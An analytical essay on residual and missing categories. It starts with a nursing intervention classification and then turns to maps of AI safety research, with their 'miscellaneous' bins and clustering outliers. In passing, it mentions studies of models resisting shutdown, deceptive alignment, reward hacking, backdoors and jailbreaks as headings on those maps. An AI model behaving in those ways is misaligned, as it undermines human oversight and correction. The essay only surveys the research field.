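One argument for why a missing category harms work is that work without a code leaves no record, so nobody can count it. Uncounted work gets no line in the accounts, so it loses money to work that has one. Without records, researchers also cannot show that the work does any good. Bowker and colleagues write that work that information systems do not represent is "at a huge disadvantage" because nobody can evaluate, account for or reward it. They also quote John King's remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time", even when the numbers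 are doubtful.

The nursing case supports some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | What happened in nursing | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No code, so no record | Hospitals destroyed nurses' notes, and nurses often skipped care plans | The loss is documented; the missing code as its cause is inferred |
| No record, so no count | Nursing had no standard terms in which to add up its work across hospitals | Documented |
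| No count, so no cost line | Accountants folded nursing into the room price | The missing line is documented; its cause is partly inferred |
| No cost line, so less money | Bowker and colleagues warn of this but compare no budgets | Inferred |
| No record, so no research base | Researchers lacked common terms, and doctors ignored the notes | Partly documented; influence also runs the other way |

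The first step is weaker than it sounds, because nurses did write things down and hospitals threw the notes away. Hospitals might have kept coded entries, which take less space and are easier to add up, but that is a guess. McCloskey herself observed in 1981 that nurses wrote few care plans, even though hospital accreditors and Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, required them. The form existed, but the record was still missing because nurses had patients to look after.

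A code doesn't guarantee a good record, either. The Iowa team suspected that some nurses using the computerised list picked from the choices already on the screen instead of searching for the right one, much as a doctor might record a favourite cause of death.

Members of the team told Bowker, Star and Timmermans that nurses filled in for physical therapists on weekends, and that the nursing department did not always get paid for this. Sometimes the money went to the hospital at large, sometimes to the physical therapy department, and sometimes nobody claimed it. Physical therapy had a name and a price, but the accounts had no way to show that a nurse had done it, although the story is usually taken to show what happens to work that nobody has named. A longer list of tasks would have helped only if the hospital had also recorded who performed each one and agreed to pay accordingly.

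There is hardly any direct evidence that the way nursing appears in a hospital's accounts affects its funding. The nurses drew salaries throughout, and somebody still pays a cost that is included in the room price. An administrator could just as easily protect the bundled cost because patients obviously need rooms as cut it because no one can say what it buys. Figures for nursing budgets before and after a hospital adopted the codes would help to show which is more likely, but Bowker and colleagues give none.

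Work that has no code is harder to study, which makes it harder to produce the research needed to get one. To get "culture brokerage" onto the list of nursing interventions, the Iowa researcher Toni Tripp-Reimer first had to get it into the research literature as something nurses already did. Another member of the team, whose proposed intervention was turned down for lack of research evidence, planned to publish a paper about it and then submit it again, citing herself. People with the time and standing to publish can get around the problem this way, which gives an advantage to work that academics happen to like.

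Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, describes a similar chain in universities. She invited a young Dutch colleague to submit an article to a journal she helped edit. He thought the journal suited his work but declined because it was not on his department's list of approved journals. The department wanted articles in journals covered by the science citation index so that it could show its government funders hard numbers on the impact of its research. To get a new journal into the index, the editors would have needed letters from eminent scholars. This is one anecdote, but it documents something the nursing case leaves to inference. A person changed what he did because a list lacked an entry, and he did so before any funder had cut anything.

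A chain of plausible steps is less plausible than any one of them. If each of four steps held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the harm would travel the whole way in

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or about 41% of cases. The 80% is invented and the steps are probably not independent, so the figure proves nothing about nursing. It does show why somebody who accepts every link as likely should still want to see the budgets.

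### The case against naming everything

Even if the whole chain holds, people should not necessarily want their work on the list, because a manager who can count work can also time, audit and cut it.

Lucy Suchman (1995), an anthropologist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, warned designers in *Making Work Visible* that people describe work from some position and in someone's interest, so a description is never simply a picture of what goes on. She also noted that in many service jobs, the better the work is done, the less the people who benefit notice it. Workers in such jobs may badly need a description of what they do, but they have reason to ask who will write it and why. Star and Strauss similarly argued that visibility can bring legitimacy and rescue people from obscurity, but can also bring surveillance and more paperwork. They observed this even among high-status workers,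 such as American doctors who complained that insurers' controls kept them from practising proper medicine.

The researchers who developed the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) also estimated how long each intervention takes on average and the minimum education needed to perform it. *Estimated Time and Educational Requirements to Perform NIC Interventions* (Bulechek and Dochterman, 2003) reports these estimates, made by small groups from the research team, for all 486 interventions in the third edition. (Dochterman is the same person as McCloskey.) The groups put 20% of the interventions at under 15 minutes and 21% at over an hour. They judged that more than 70% required a registered nurse with basic training and 16% required one with further training. They considered the remaining 14%, about 68 interventions, suitable for nursing assistants or practical nurses, who have less training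 and generally earn less.

The two researchers offered these estimates as a starting point for costing, planning and reimbursement. An administrator looking for savings could read the same table as a list of 68 tasks to take away from registered nurses. In a hurry, the administrator might also assume that those tasks fill 14% of the hours, which on a ward with 20 full-time registered nurses would come to 2.8 full-time jobs. The real number can't be worked out from the ratings, because a task that a nurse does twenty times a shift counts as one entry, the same as a task she does once a year. So 14% of the entries may take up 3% of the hours or 40%.

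Nurses use judgement constantly, and when a list spells out each activity, somebody may check whether they followed it. Ina Wagner, who studied computerised care plans in French and Austrian hospitals, thought that nurses might gain recognition and more say over how patients' problems are defined, but that what their employers could bill for might also shape their practice. If a hospital could bill for teaching a patient to cough but not for sitting quietly with him, a nurse with ten minutes left would have a reason to teach him to cough. Nardi describes Libby Bishop's research on offices, which found the same problem on a smaller scale. People use small evasions to smooth over feelings and rearrange their day, and a system that makes everything explicit takes that freedom away.

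A new list can also displace what people knew before it existed. The nursing scholar William Cody complained in 1995 that the Iowa team was excluding the theorists who had first established nursing as an academic field, and was adopting the language of only one school of thought. The team replied that it had gone beyond the grand theories and did not need to debate them. Nurses at one test hospital, who had to learn the codes along with a new computer system, said it was like moving to a new country every day. They felt they had gone from experts to novices.

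Even a successful description of work can backfire, because the work may then look easy. Forsythe saw this happen to ethnographers. They had persuaded companies that observing people at work was worth paying for, and companies then began to offer three-day courses in it.

### When is each side right?

McCloskey had heard the objection about hospital administrators and did not deny it. She told her interviewers that naming nursing work "may create some problems", but that it brought nurses into the mainstream and made them accountable for what they did, as physicians had long been. She preferred that nurses deal with those questions rather than leave them tacit.

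The best support for her view is that obscurity is a poor defence against cuts. In the late 1990s Apple closed its company library, which Nardi considered one of the best industrial libraries in the world. Shortly before, the head of the library had shown a senior executive around in the hope of saving it. The executive said, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" No one had timed the librarians or coded their tasks, but that did not protect them. Nardi blames the closure only partly on the invisibility of their work, and a firm that was cutting its budget might have closed the library anyway. But the executive plainly didn't know what he would lose by closing it.

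Some descriptions have also improved the work. After Muller and his colleagues showed what telephone operators actually did, they redesigned a partly automated directory assistance system, changing how it divided each call between machine and human. Customers and operators both accepted it better than the earlier prototype, and it saved time on each inquiry. The operators took part in the redesign, which surely helped. In the survey of indirect care, the list of 26 tasks at least let nurses say that they would not delegate most of them, though they had an interest in giving that answer.

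Which side is right depends first on how far the people who control the money are from the work. A head nurse who spends every day on the ward doesn't need a code for humor to know which of her staff can calm a frightened patient. She would spend time coding it and learn nothing. But an executive who decides from tables will cut work he doesn't know about without meaning to. The case for a category is strong when work depends on someone like him. Hospitals in the 1990s, which were reorganising around computer records, had many such people.

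It also depends on what those people can do with the record. The objectors are most clearly right when a manager can split a job into timed pieces and reassign them without the workers having a say. A coarse list is then safer than a fine one, and the Iowa team's decision to stop at the intervention was sensible. The team later removed some of that protection by publishing minutes and education levels, and Cheryl Wagner and her fellow editors still print such estimates in the eighth edition. On the other hand, a loss to registered nurses need not be a loss to patients. If an assistant can do a task equally well, the hospital may be right to reassign it, and arguing for keeping the work obscure then means arguing for hiding that fact from the people who pay.

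Neither side can name everything, and the work left unnamed may become even less visible than before. Doctors' classifications used to leave much of nurses' work unspecified, on the assumption that nurses would do whatever was needed. As nurses claim a definite list of tasks, anything off the list can pass to practical nurses and technicians, who may have no list at all. Bowker and Star call such work "doubly invisible". People who believe a list is complete have no reason to look for what it omits, and they won't find it in the records, which contain only work that had a code.

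## How do maps of AI safety research handle work that does not fit?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some people map this work to see who is doing what and where more money or staff would help. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a list from 2023, gives this reason in its opening lines. Others map the work to set priorities for future research, as in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

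Mapmakers first have to decide what counts as AI safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the field has no leading journal to consult and "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out". ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, therefore wrote its own definition. Other mapmakers have to do the same, so what a map shows about the field depends partly on its maker's definition.

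Four things can happen to work that fits a map badly. Suppose a small company is making a video game for studying AI systems, and a mapmaker's headings are interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), evaluations (testing what models do) and theory. The mapmaker can put the company under "miscellaneous", a residual category. Or the mapmaker can stretch "evaluations" to cover it, and if this happens often, "evaluations" becomes a catch-all. If the map covers only published papers, a scope exclusion leaves the company out. Or the mapmaker may never hear of the company, and its work stays uncollected.

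Readers can count only the work that a map puts in a "miscellaneous" section. They have to read the entries under a heading to see that it has been stretched, and the notes on method to see that work was excluded. They can notice uncollected work only if they already know about it. A map with a small "miscellaneous" section may therefore still have handled a lot of work badly.

### Three editions of one list

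The Shallow Reviews are yearly lists of research agendas in technical AI safety, roughly the part of the field that works on AI systems rather than on laws or institutions. An agenda is a line of research, often shared by several groups. The lists are "shallow" because the reviewers are not specialists in most of the work and, in 2024, spent about an hour on each entry.

The 2023 edition had four headings: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. Each piece of work went to one cluster. The authors moved the rest into a separate post, *Appendices to the live agendas*, as "a token gesture toward readability". The post held earlier reviews, abandoned ideas, proposals from biology, organisations that support other people's research, and "a bunch of things which don't fit elsewhere". One of its lists, "Meta, mysteries, more", has 13 entries,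 including decision theory, a company described only as "making a game", and the new British and American government laboratories.

A reader pointed out that the appendix was not very long and that separating it from the main post, which was supposed to be an index, made the index harder to use. The author agreed, and the appendices are now at the end of the main review. Before that, searching the main list for the game company would have found nothing.

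*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) brought the leftovers into the main structure as section 6, "Miscellaneous", which covered work that was hard to classify and groups "making lots of bets rather than following one agenda". Most of its entries are organisations, and few are obscure. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several of OpenAI's safety teams, the British government's AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit whose one-line summary is "do what needs doing, any type of work". The section even lists a group that had turned to governance, with a note that it was out of scope.

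Large organisations were left over here because they did many things, unlike the jobs in the Australian occupation standard's residual category, which were left over because few people did them.

The authors wrote that much of the "juiciest" work had ended up in the section, which suggested "that our taxonomy isn't right, or that tree data structures aren't". Parsons advised critics to look for a theory's weak points in its residual categories, and the authors did this with their own list. Better branches would fix a wrong taxonomy but not the limits of a tree, because a strict tree puts each item on only one branch, and a group with five lines of research belongs on five. The remark about quality was only an impression, since the authors did not score the work in the section against the rest.

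*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) no longer has a single large section for work that does not fit. It gives the big AI companies a section called "Labs" and sorts agendas more by type of solution and less by who leads them, changes that could have emptied the old section. A design consultancy's search for neglected ideas, which was in "Miscellaneous" in 2024, has its own heading with three outputs. The remaining work is in three smaller bins inside other sections.

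| Leftover heading, 2025 | Outputs | Outputs in the whole section | Share of the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other interpretability | 19 | 202 | 9% |
| Other evals | 20 | 183 | 11% |
| Other corrigibility | 9 | 19 | 47% |

Outside the "Labs" section, the list has 74 headings with 772 outputs between them. The three bins hold 48 of these, or about 6%. As in 2024, an output can appear under more than one heading. It is counted each time here, so the number of separate works is somewhat lower. The invented field of 100 topics from the first section would leave about 7% over after 71 names. The match is probably luck, since nobody knows how many topics AI safety has.

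The small total hides some variation. Corrigibility, the study of how to make AI systems accept correction or shutdown, has only two headings, and one of them is "Other". The three bins average 16 outputs each, compared with about ten for the average heading, so they are large enough to matter beside the named agendas.

The labels of the "other" categories don't reliably indicate what they contain. "Other interpretability" is a true residual category, which the review describes only as interpretability that does not fit elsewhere. "Other evals" covers tests for particular properties, such as honesty, resistance to shutdown and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), each of which could have had its own heading. "Other corrigibility" has a positive description, about finding and reporting obstacles to corrigible behaviour, so it might have had a more specific name if someone had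 thought of one.

The largest heading on the whole list, "Various Redteams", has 57 outputs and could be counted as a catch-all. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to see what it does, is a recognised activity, and its practitioners may know what belongs under the heading. But the description also covers deliberately causing bad behaviour to test theories, and the word "various" suggests that the authors did not see one agenda in it. If it is counted as a catch-all, work without a specific place rises from 48 outputs to 105, or 14% of the list. Within the evaluations section, it rises to 77 of 183 outputs, or 42%.

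### What never reached the list

According to *Methodology*, the authors collected every paper on the preprint site arXiv that had "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added posts from two discussion sites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, as well as other people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter. They kept between 700 and 800 of the more than 3,000 links they found. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200. The authors say the list grew both because the field did and because they searched harder.

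A language model then filtered the links for relevance and suggested a heading for each. This step had "systematic omissions", so the authors manually reviewed and reclassified the links that passed the filter. They had set the filter to keep doubtful cases, but reviewing only what passed is still much better at catching irrelevant papers than at finding relevant ones that the filter dropped. Those dropped papers remain uncollected. The authors warn that the absence of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

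They also tried having AI rebuild the headings from the papers. The results "weren't very good", and they went back to revising the tree by hand.

The maps' exclusions are mostly explicit. The 2025 edition leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, general capability tests, and work close to products or technical policy, such as standards and secure data centres. The boundary is not sharp, since the list still includes 34 outputs under "Capability evals". Organisations that were active but published nothing go in a separate list at the end, like a census code for "not stated".

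Some maps include work that fits poorly but mark it as marginal. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, has 31 topics and no "other" category. It describes the last four, which include fairness and user interface design, as "less associated with 'safety'" and covers them only briefly.

The authors write in the 2025 method that they try to include early-stage work but mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. The 2024 edition similarly excluded exploratory research without a manifesto. A search that depends on papers, public posts and familiar keywords will keep missing the same sort of work each year. This distorts the map more than random omissions would, because those would shrink every heading by about the same proportion and leave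 the picture roughly right.

One reader of the 2023 edition thought that most of the alignment research that will matter in the end is done under other names, such as control theory or differential geometry. If so, a search for "AI alignment" will not find it. This also makes the claim hard to check, since testing it requires some other way to recognise the work.

Another reader accused the 2023 list of a "LessWrong bias" and named 16 university projects funded by the US National Science Foundation under a programme on safe learning systems. The author replied that governance and political economy were out of scope because the post was "already unmanageable" without them. The author also said that only one of the funded researchers seemed to be doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). The reader had looked at the abstracts and thought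 most were relevant. The 2024 edition listed the programme under "Miscellaneous".

Within about a year, the programme went from being absent, to being judged mostly irrelevant, to being placed in the leftover section. It had been running the whole time, but the authors' knowledge of it and their view of where safety research ends had changed. The four fates can also be hard to tell apart from outside. Before the author answered, readers of the list could not have known whether the projects were missing because of a rule or a gap in the search.

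A researcher who had an entry in 2023 and none in 2024 pointed out the omission in a comment, and the authors added a section. Comments can repair omissions this way, but they work best for people who read the list and feel comfortable on the site where it appears. The 2024 authors found it hard to track down researchers "who don't post here", so they searched conferences that year.

No fourth edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but newer counts of conference papers have. *Whose Safety?* (2026), from November, sorts 69,290 papers into four classes: AI ethics and fairness; the safety of highly capable systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; and a residual class for papers that focus on none of these. The residual class contains the rest of AI research, so a safety paper that the classifier fails to recognise ends up among ordinary papers about improving models,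 where people studying safety are unlikely to look for it. The corpus also leaves out workshop papers and several other kinds of publication.

Another 2026 count covers papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model picked out 2,328 safety papers and assigned each to one of 17 subdomains. The subdomain totals add up to exactly 2,328, so no papers were left over. That is little evidence of how well the papers fit, because the scheme had no "other" category and a paper that matched none of the subdomains still had to be assigned to one.

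The same count found nine papers on AI control, research on safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. The 2025 Shallow Review lists 22 outputs on control from a single year. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the conference count gives each paper only one subdomain. But the people who made the count also say that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts. Someone who knew the field only through these three conferences would think that hardly anybody worked on control.

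### Sorting whole organisations

The shares are very different when a mapmaker sorts organisations instead of papers. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) sorted organisations and put the field at the equivalent of about 300 people working full time on technical research and 100 on non-technical work. The non-technical table had an "Other" row of ten people. McAleese based it on Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance", about eight of which belonged to researchers at none of the listed organisations. The row is an unusual residual category because it represents people whom the main search did not reach. It improves the total but does not describe what those people do.

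McAleese updated the count in September 2025, to about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. He found organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. He assigned each technical organisation to one category. The largest is "Misc technical AI safety research", with 17 of the 70 rows and 220 FTEs. That is about 34% of the total, using either the 645 printed under the table or the 649 its rows add up to. Interpretability is second, with 122 FTEs. Apart Research appears twice in the miscellaneous category, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and removing either row lowers the category's share to between 30% and 33%.

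McAleese describes the category as mostly empirical research that is not purely about the safety of language models, together with work that covers several areas. The work covering several areas explains much of the category's size. For example, if an organisation has ten people each on interpretability, evaluations and control, a map that allows one label per organisation has no accurate label for it, so all 30 people go under "misc". A map of papers would put all the organisation's work under named headings.

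If this is right, large organisations should end up in the miscellaneous category more often, because they are more likely to have several lines of work. To some extent, they do. The miscellaneous rows average about 13 FTEs, compared with about eight for the other rows, and include Google DeepMind, which has 30.

The alternative is to count all of an organization's safety staff under one line of work. McAleese put all of Anthropic's 40 FTEs under interpretability, which overcounts that category because the company's safety staff also work on other things. If he had treated Anthropic as he treated Google DeepMind, the figure for interpretability would be a third lower and the miscellaneous category would be even larger.

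A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the table counted only people at AI safety organisations, leaving out many who do such research in universities or companies without calling it AI safety. The researcher also noted that Chinese groups were largely missing, including some that call themselves AI safety institutes, and put the Center's own technical staff at about 18 FTEs rather than the 10 in the table. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing. Other counts may have been too high. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 FTEs in the non-technical table guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

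McAleese largely accepted the first objection and said he might add an "other" category for researchers who divide their time between safety and other work. This would make the total more accurate, but he would still have to find those researchers to show who they were and what they studied.

Bowker and Star claim that residual categories become "clogged and bloated" when people deny that things can belong in two places. The difference between the two maps is consistent with this: the one that gives each organisation a single label has 34% left over, while the 2025 Shallow Review, which sorts outputs and allows several headings, has 6%. The comparison is rough, since the maps also differ in their headings and in what they cover. Software that sorts papers offers a closer test.

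### Papers that the software leaves over

A mapmaker with thousands of papers may let a program find the topics. One common choice is HDBSCAN, which looks for groups of similar documents and creates a residual category as it goes. Before it runs, a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, which amounts to giving it a position in space, with similar texts close together. For each paper *a*, HDBSCAN finds the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. This is the core distance c(a), which is short where papers are crowded and long where they are sparse. The program then replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) between two papers with

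m(a, b) = max{c(a), c(b), d(a, b)}

Suppose two papers in a crowded area are 0.05 apart and each has a core distance of 0.1. Their new distance is 0.1. A third paper has a core distance of 0.55 and lies 0.5 from one of them. The new distance between that pair is 0.55, and the third paper can't be closer than that to any other paper. HDBSCAN links papers whose new distance is within a threshold, then lowers the threshold. The third paper loses all its links once the threshold drops below 0.55, while the first two stay linked down to 0.1. Groups that stay linked as the threshold falls become clusters if they have enough members. HDBSCAN labels all other papers "noise".

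A paper can be classed as noise simply because few people write about its subject, although the word suggests errors or rubbish. The minimum number of members for a cluster works much like the size rule for Australian occupations. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), a study of themes in AI papers, set the minimum at 300 sentences.

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many research papers fit no topic in *LLLMs*. They started with almost 250,000 papers and used keywords and a language model to find 14,648 that discuss the limitations of language models, a subject that overlaps with AI safety. They then ran HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, separately on 2,387 papers from conferences, mostly in computational linguistics, and on 12,261 preprints. It found seven topics in the conference papers and left 13.1% as outliers. In the preprints, it found 15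 topics and left 14.1% as outliers, bringing the total to about 2,000 papers.

Kostikova and colleagues arrived at these figures after reassigning some outliers. In their first runs, they saw that many outliers lay between clusters rather than in isolation, so they moved each such paper into its most probable topic if it was close enough to a paper already in a cluster. A paper between two clusters is quite likely to be about two things, so the program had at first labeled as noise some of the work that belonged in more than one place.

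They also tried LLooM, which drafts a list of topics and then has a language model check every paper against every topic. A paper can belong to several. The share of papers left over fell to 7.5% for the conference papers and 6.7% for the preprints. A longer list of topics may explain some of the drop for the conference papers, where LLooM used 13 topics and HDBSCAN used seven. For the preprints, both methods used 15 topics, and the share still fell by half. The preprint result is the best evidence here that letting papers belong to several topics shrinks a residual category. However, the two lists of 15 differ, and LLooM's largest preprint topic, "Trustworthiness", is broad enough to take in many papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiple memberships.

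Minimum cluster sizes matter more for a small field. Kostikova and colleagues required at least 25 papers for a cluster of conference papers and 40 for a cluster of preprints. Of the 74 headings in the 2025 Shallow Review, only four have 25 or more outputs, and only two have 40. With these settings, a clustering program run on that list would have to merge most of the agendas that the review lists separately, or label them as noise. An analyst can lower the minimum for a smaller collection, but will then get more clusters that reflect chance similarities in wording.

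The share of noise also varies widely with the material. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, warns that BERTopic, a popular package that uses HDBSCAN, often leaves a large part of the data without a topic. In a second study of AI agents' posts, *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), the software first left 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts without a topic. The researchers then had it move every outlier to the nearest topic, however distant, so about half the posts ended up with a topic that the first pass had not given them. Short online posts are presumably harder to sort than abstracts, so these outlier rates are a poor guide to research papers.

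## Where does conceptual AI safety research land?

Conceptual research clarifies problems and builds theory by argument or mathematics, mostly without experiments on models. For the most part, maps of AI safety do not put it in a residual category, though a reader of Bowker and Star might expect them to, because it is often at an early stage, hard to describe and done by very few people.

Agent foundations is the study of what an agent is and how it should reason and decide, especially when it is part of the world it reasons about. In the theory of corrigibility, Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, so they have no reason to resist shutdown. A threat model is an account of how AI could lead to disaster. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one called "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence as AI replaces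 them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI seizing power.

### Small classes with names

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 65 of the 772 outputs counted earlier, or about 8%, in its "Theory" section. For most of its agendas, the reviewers also estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on them.

| Heading under "Theory" | Outputs | Estimated FTEs |
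|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | not given |
| Behavior alignment theory | 10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | 9 | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | 5–10 |

Only "Other corrigibility" is a residual category, and it holds nine of the section's outputs (14%). At least three of the nine are cryptography papers, mainly about hidden backdoors in models. They have little to do with shutdown, and the reviewers presumably put them there because no other category fit better. So some theory from a neighbouring discipline ended up in a residual category, while most of the field's own theoretical work has named categories.

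Decision theory was in the appendix in 2023, but in 2025 it appears in the description of agent foundations.

McAleese's 2025 table of organisations gives a similar picture. Its agent foundations category has four organisations and 18 FTEs, and its theoretical research category has one organisation with four FTEs. Together they make up about 3% of the technical total. The table also has smaller categories, such as "Brain-like AGI safety", with one researcher, and "Lock-in risk research", which concerns a threat model, with two people.

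A size rule like the one for Australian occupations would have eliminated all of these. McAleese seems to have given distinctive work its own categories and put mixed work under "misc", which favours theory groups because they tend to be small and to do one thing. Conceptual work inside a larger organisation can end up under "misc" with everything else the organisation does. Google DeepMind, for example, has a Causal Incentives Working Group, which does theoretical research on what behaviour an AI system's training incentivises, but the whole company is under "misc". So is the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which closed in 2024.

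Small named classes are also fragile. The entry for "Tiling agents", the study of how a system could modify itself and keep its goals, lists only one researcher, Abram Demski. Agendas without public output go to the end of the list (see *Methodology*), so an agenda with one researcher can lose its place if that person publishes nothing for a year. The largest agent foundations group in McAleese's table, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is listed as closing in 2024. It reappears in the non-technical table under "advocacy", with half as many people. Without MIRI's ten FTEs, the two theory categories have 12 FTEs, or about 2% of the staff still active in 2025.

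### Where it goes missing

Plenty of conceptual work in the 2025 Shallow Review lies outside "Theory", so a count of that section alone would miss it. The philosopher David Chalmers's paper on propositional interpretability (reading a system's beliefs and goals from its internals) is in "Other interpretability", along with a reading list on the philosophy of the subject. Ryan Greenblatt's essay on why misalignment risks grow with capability is in "Capability evals", although it is an argument and not a test. Threat models have no heading, and the gradual disempowerment paper is in "Aligned to who?", a class for methods that take account of people's differing values.

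Some arguments are listed but not counted as outputs. "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" appears as a critique of two agendas but is not among the outputs listed for either. This makes sense in a list of agendas, since the essay belongs to none and argues against several. But a theorist who spends a year showing that a popular method cannot work may add nothing to the totals.

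Older conceptual work also supplied the map's vocabulary. The reviewers tag agendas with problems they might solve, such as "Instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money or power), and someone had to identify those problems first. The reviewers acknowledge this role when they describe the mathematical and philosophical approach as "providing concepts for the other approaches". A count of one year's outputs doesn't measure how much later researchers rely on a concept from ten years before.

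The review omits other work entirely. The reviewers concentrate on papers and blog posts and exclude from their scope what they call "gdoc samizdat", drafts that researchers pass around privately. This probably affects theory more than experiments, because an argument can circulate for years in a document and a few conversations. The reviewers could also easily miss arguments made in forum comments, since they collected posts. They searched arXiv but do not list PhilArchive, where many philosophers post their drafts, among their sources, so a philosopher's paper may be missing unless they found it through somebody's reading list.

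*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* shows how theory can disappear from view even when a taxonomy includes it. The taxonomy sorts the field by research area and deliberately does not separate theoretical from empirical work. Agent foundations still has its own topic, next to formal verification and program synthesis. But corrigibility, instrumental convergence and deceptive alignment (a model behaving well only because it expects to gain by it) are examples under "Optimization pressure & failure modes", along with reward hacking, which researchers regularly observe in experiments. "Scalable oversight" includes both theoretical and experimental work on debate, a proposal for supervising strong systems by having them argue against each other.

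Readers can't calculate theory's share of the field from this taxonomy. It contains no counts of papers, and its author warned that the level of detail mostly reflected familiarity with a topic, not importance. The author also told a commenter that the taxonomy was "somewhat biased towards academia".

Sorting by topic suits some readers better. Someone who wants to know whether AI systems will accept shutdown needs both the theorems and the experiments. In the Shallow Review, that person would find "Off-switching not guaranteed" under agent foundations, "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" under behavior alignment theory, and an experiment on models that resist shutdown under both "Various Redteams" and "Other evals". A taxonomy sorted by topic could list all four entries together. Someone deciding whether the field has enough theorists needs theory listed separately from experiments.

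### Legible and illegible problems

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) argues that the difference between legible and illegible problems matters for more than compiling lists. It appeared six weeks before the Shallow Review admitted to capturing mostly legible problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on decision theory, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while such a problem is plainly unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot, so they may go ahead without a solution.

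It follows, Wei Dai argues, that solving legible problems can do harm. Suppose that leaders will release a powerful system as soon as researchers have solved every problem the leaders can see. Researchers are due to solve the last legible problem in year 9 and an illegible one in year 8, so the release in year 9 comes after both. Now more people join the legible work and finish it in year 6. The release moves to year 6, two years before anyone has solved the illegible problem. If somebody had made that problem legible, the leaders would have waited for the later date:

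max(6, 8) = 8

On this reasoning, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Wei Dai adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss problems that leaders cannot see, and so to neglect them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to the AI company Anthropic prompted the post. Carlsmith said the new role was to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Wei Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field and was puzzled to feel bad about the news. Wei Dai decided the reason was a wish for philosophers to work on the problems that others could not yet see.

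Many readers doubted that leaders would delay deployment. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied that the argument still holds if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to gate deployment". With that change, however, the argument applies to fewer problems, and there may be few that would stop a company from deploying.

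A reply about Carlsmith's own job goes further. Its author thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the document describing Claude's intended behaviour was poor. If Carlsmith stayed away, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and the document would be worse. The same reply argued that the best time to work on a risk may be when it has just become legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in a model and test remedies. Wei Dai had compared the two sorts of problem "all else being equal", including how easy they are to make progress on. If legible problems are generally easier to make progress on, all else is not equal. I think this is the best objection in the thread

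is how a reader who works on experiments would probably put it, and it does not depend on what any company decides to do.

Wei Dai had anticipated a related point from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The point is that work on a legible problem, such as aligning today's models, may build the knowledge needed for a less legible one. Another commenter made the opposite argument against the same training method, saying that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse.

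Others asked who a problem has to be legible to. Gradual disempowerment seems obvious to some safety researchers and a non-issue to others. One commenter suggested that people who run experiments on current models may accept Wei Dai's logic but still consider their own subject illegible to executives. They may also expect many problems to become obvious as AI improves, in which case the useful work is preparing solutions.

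The first post gave no examples of illegible problems, because Wei Dai expected most readers to dismiss them. After many requests, Wei Dai published a list five days later in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the possibilities that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values and that much of human morality is a product of status games. One reader had already objected that philosophical problems could wait until people had a corrigible AI to help with them. Wei Dai's worry about morality is relevant to this objection, since somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the AI. The same reader suspected that many problems on any list of neglected problems would be neglected for good reason.

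Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems concerns what decision-makers understand, while a map's headings show what the mapmaker could name. This debate therefore has less to do with maps than the shared word "legible" suggests. Tiling agents has a heading, though few ministers could explain it. Ministers can easily understand jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, but much of the work on them is filed under the broad class "Various Redteams". Someone who argues for working on illegible problems is therefore not claiming that they lack categories, and giving them categories would not make an executive understand them.

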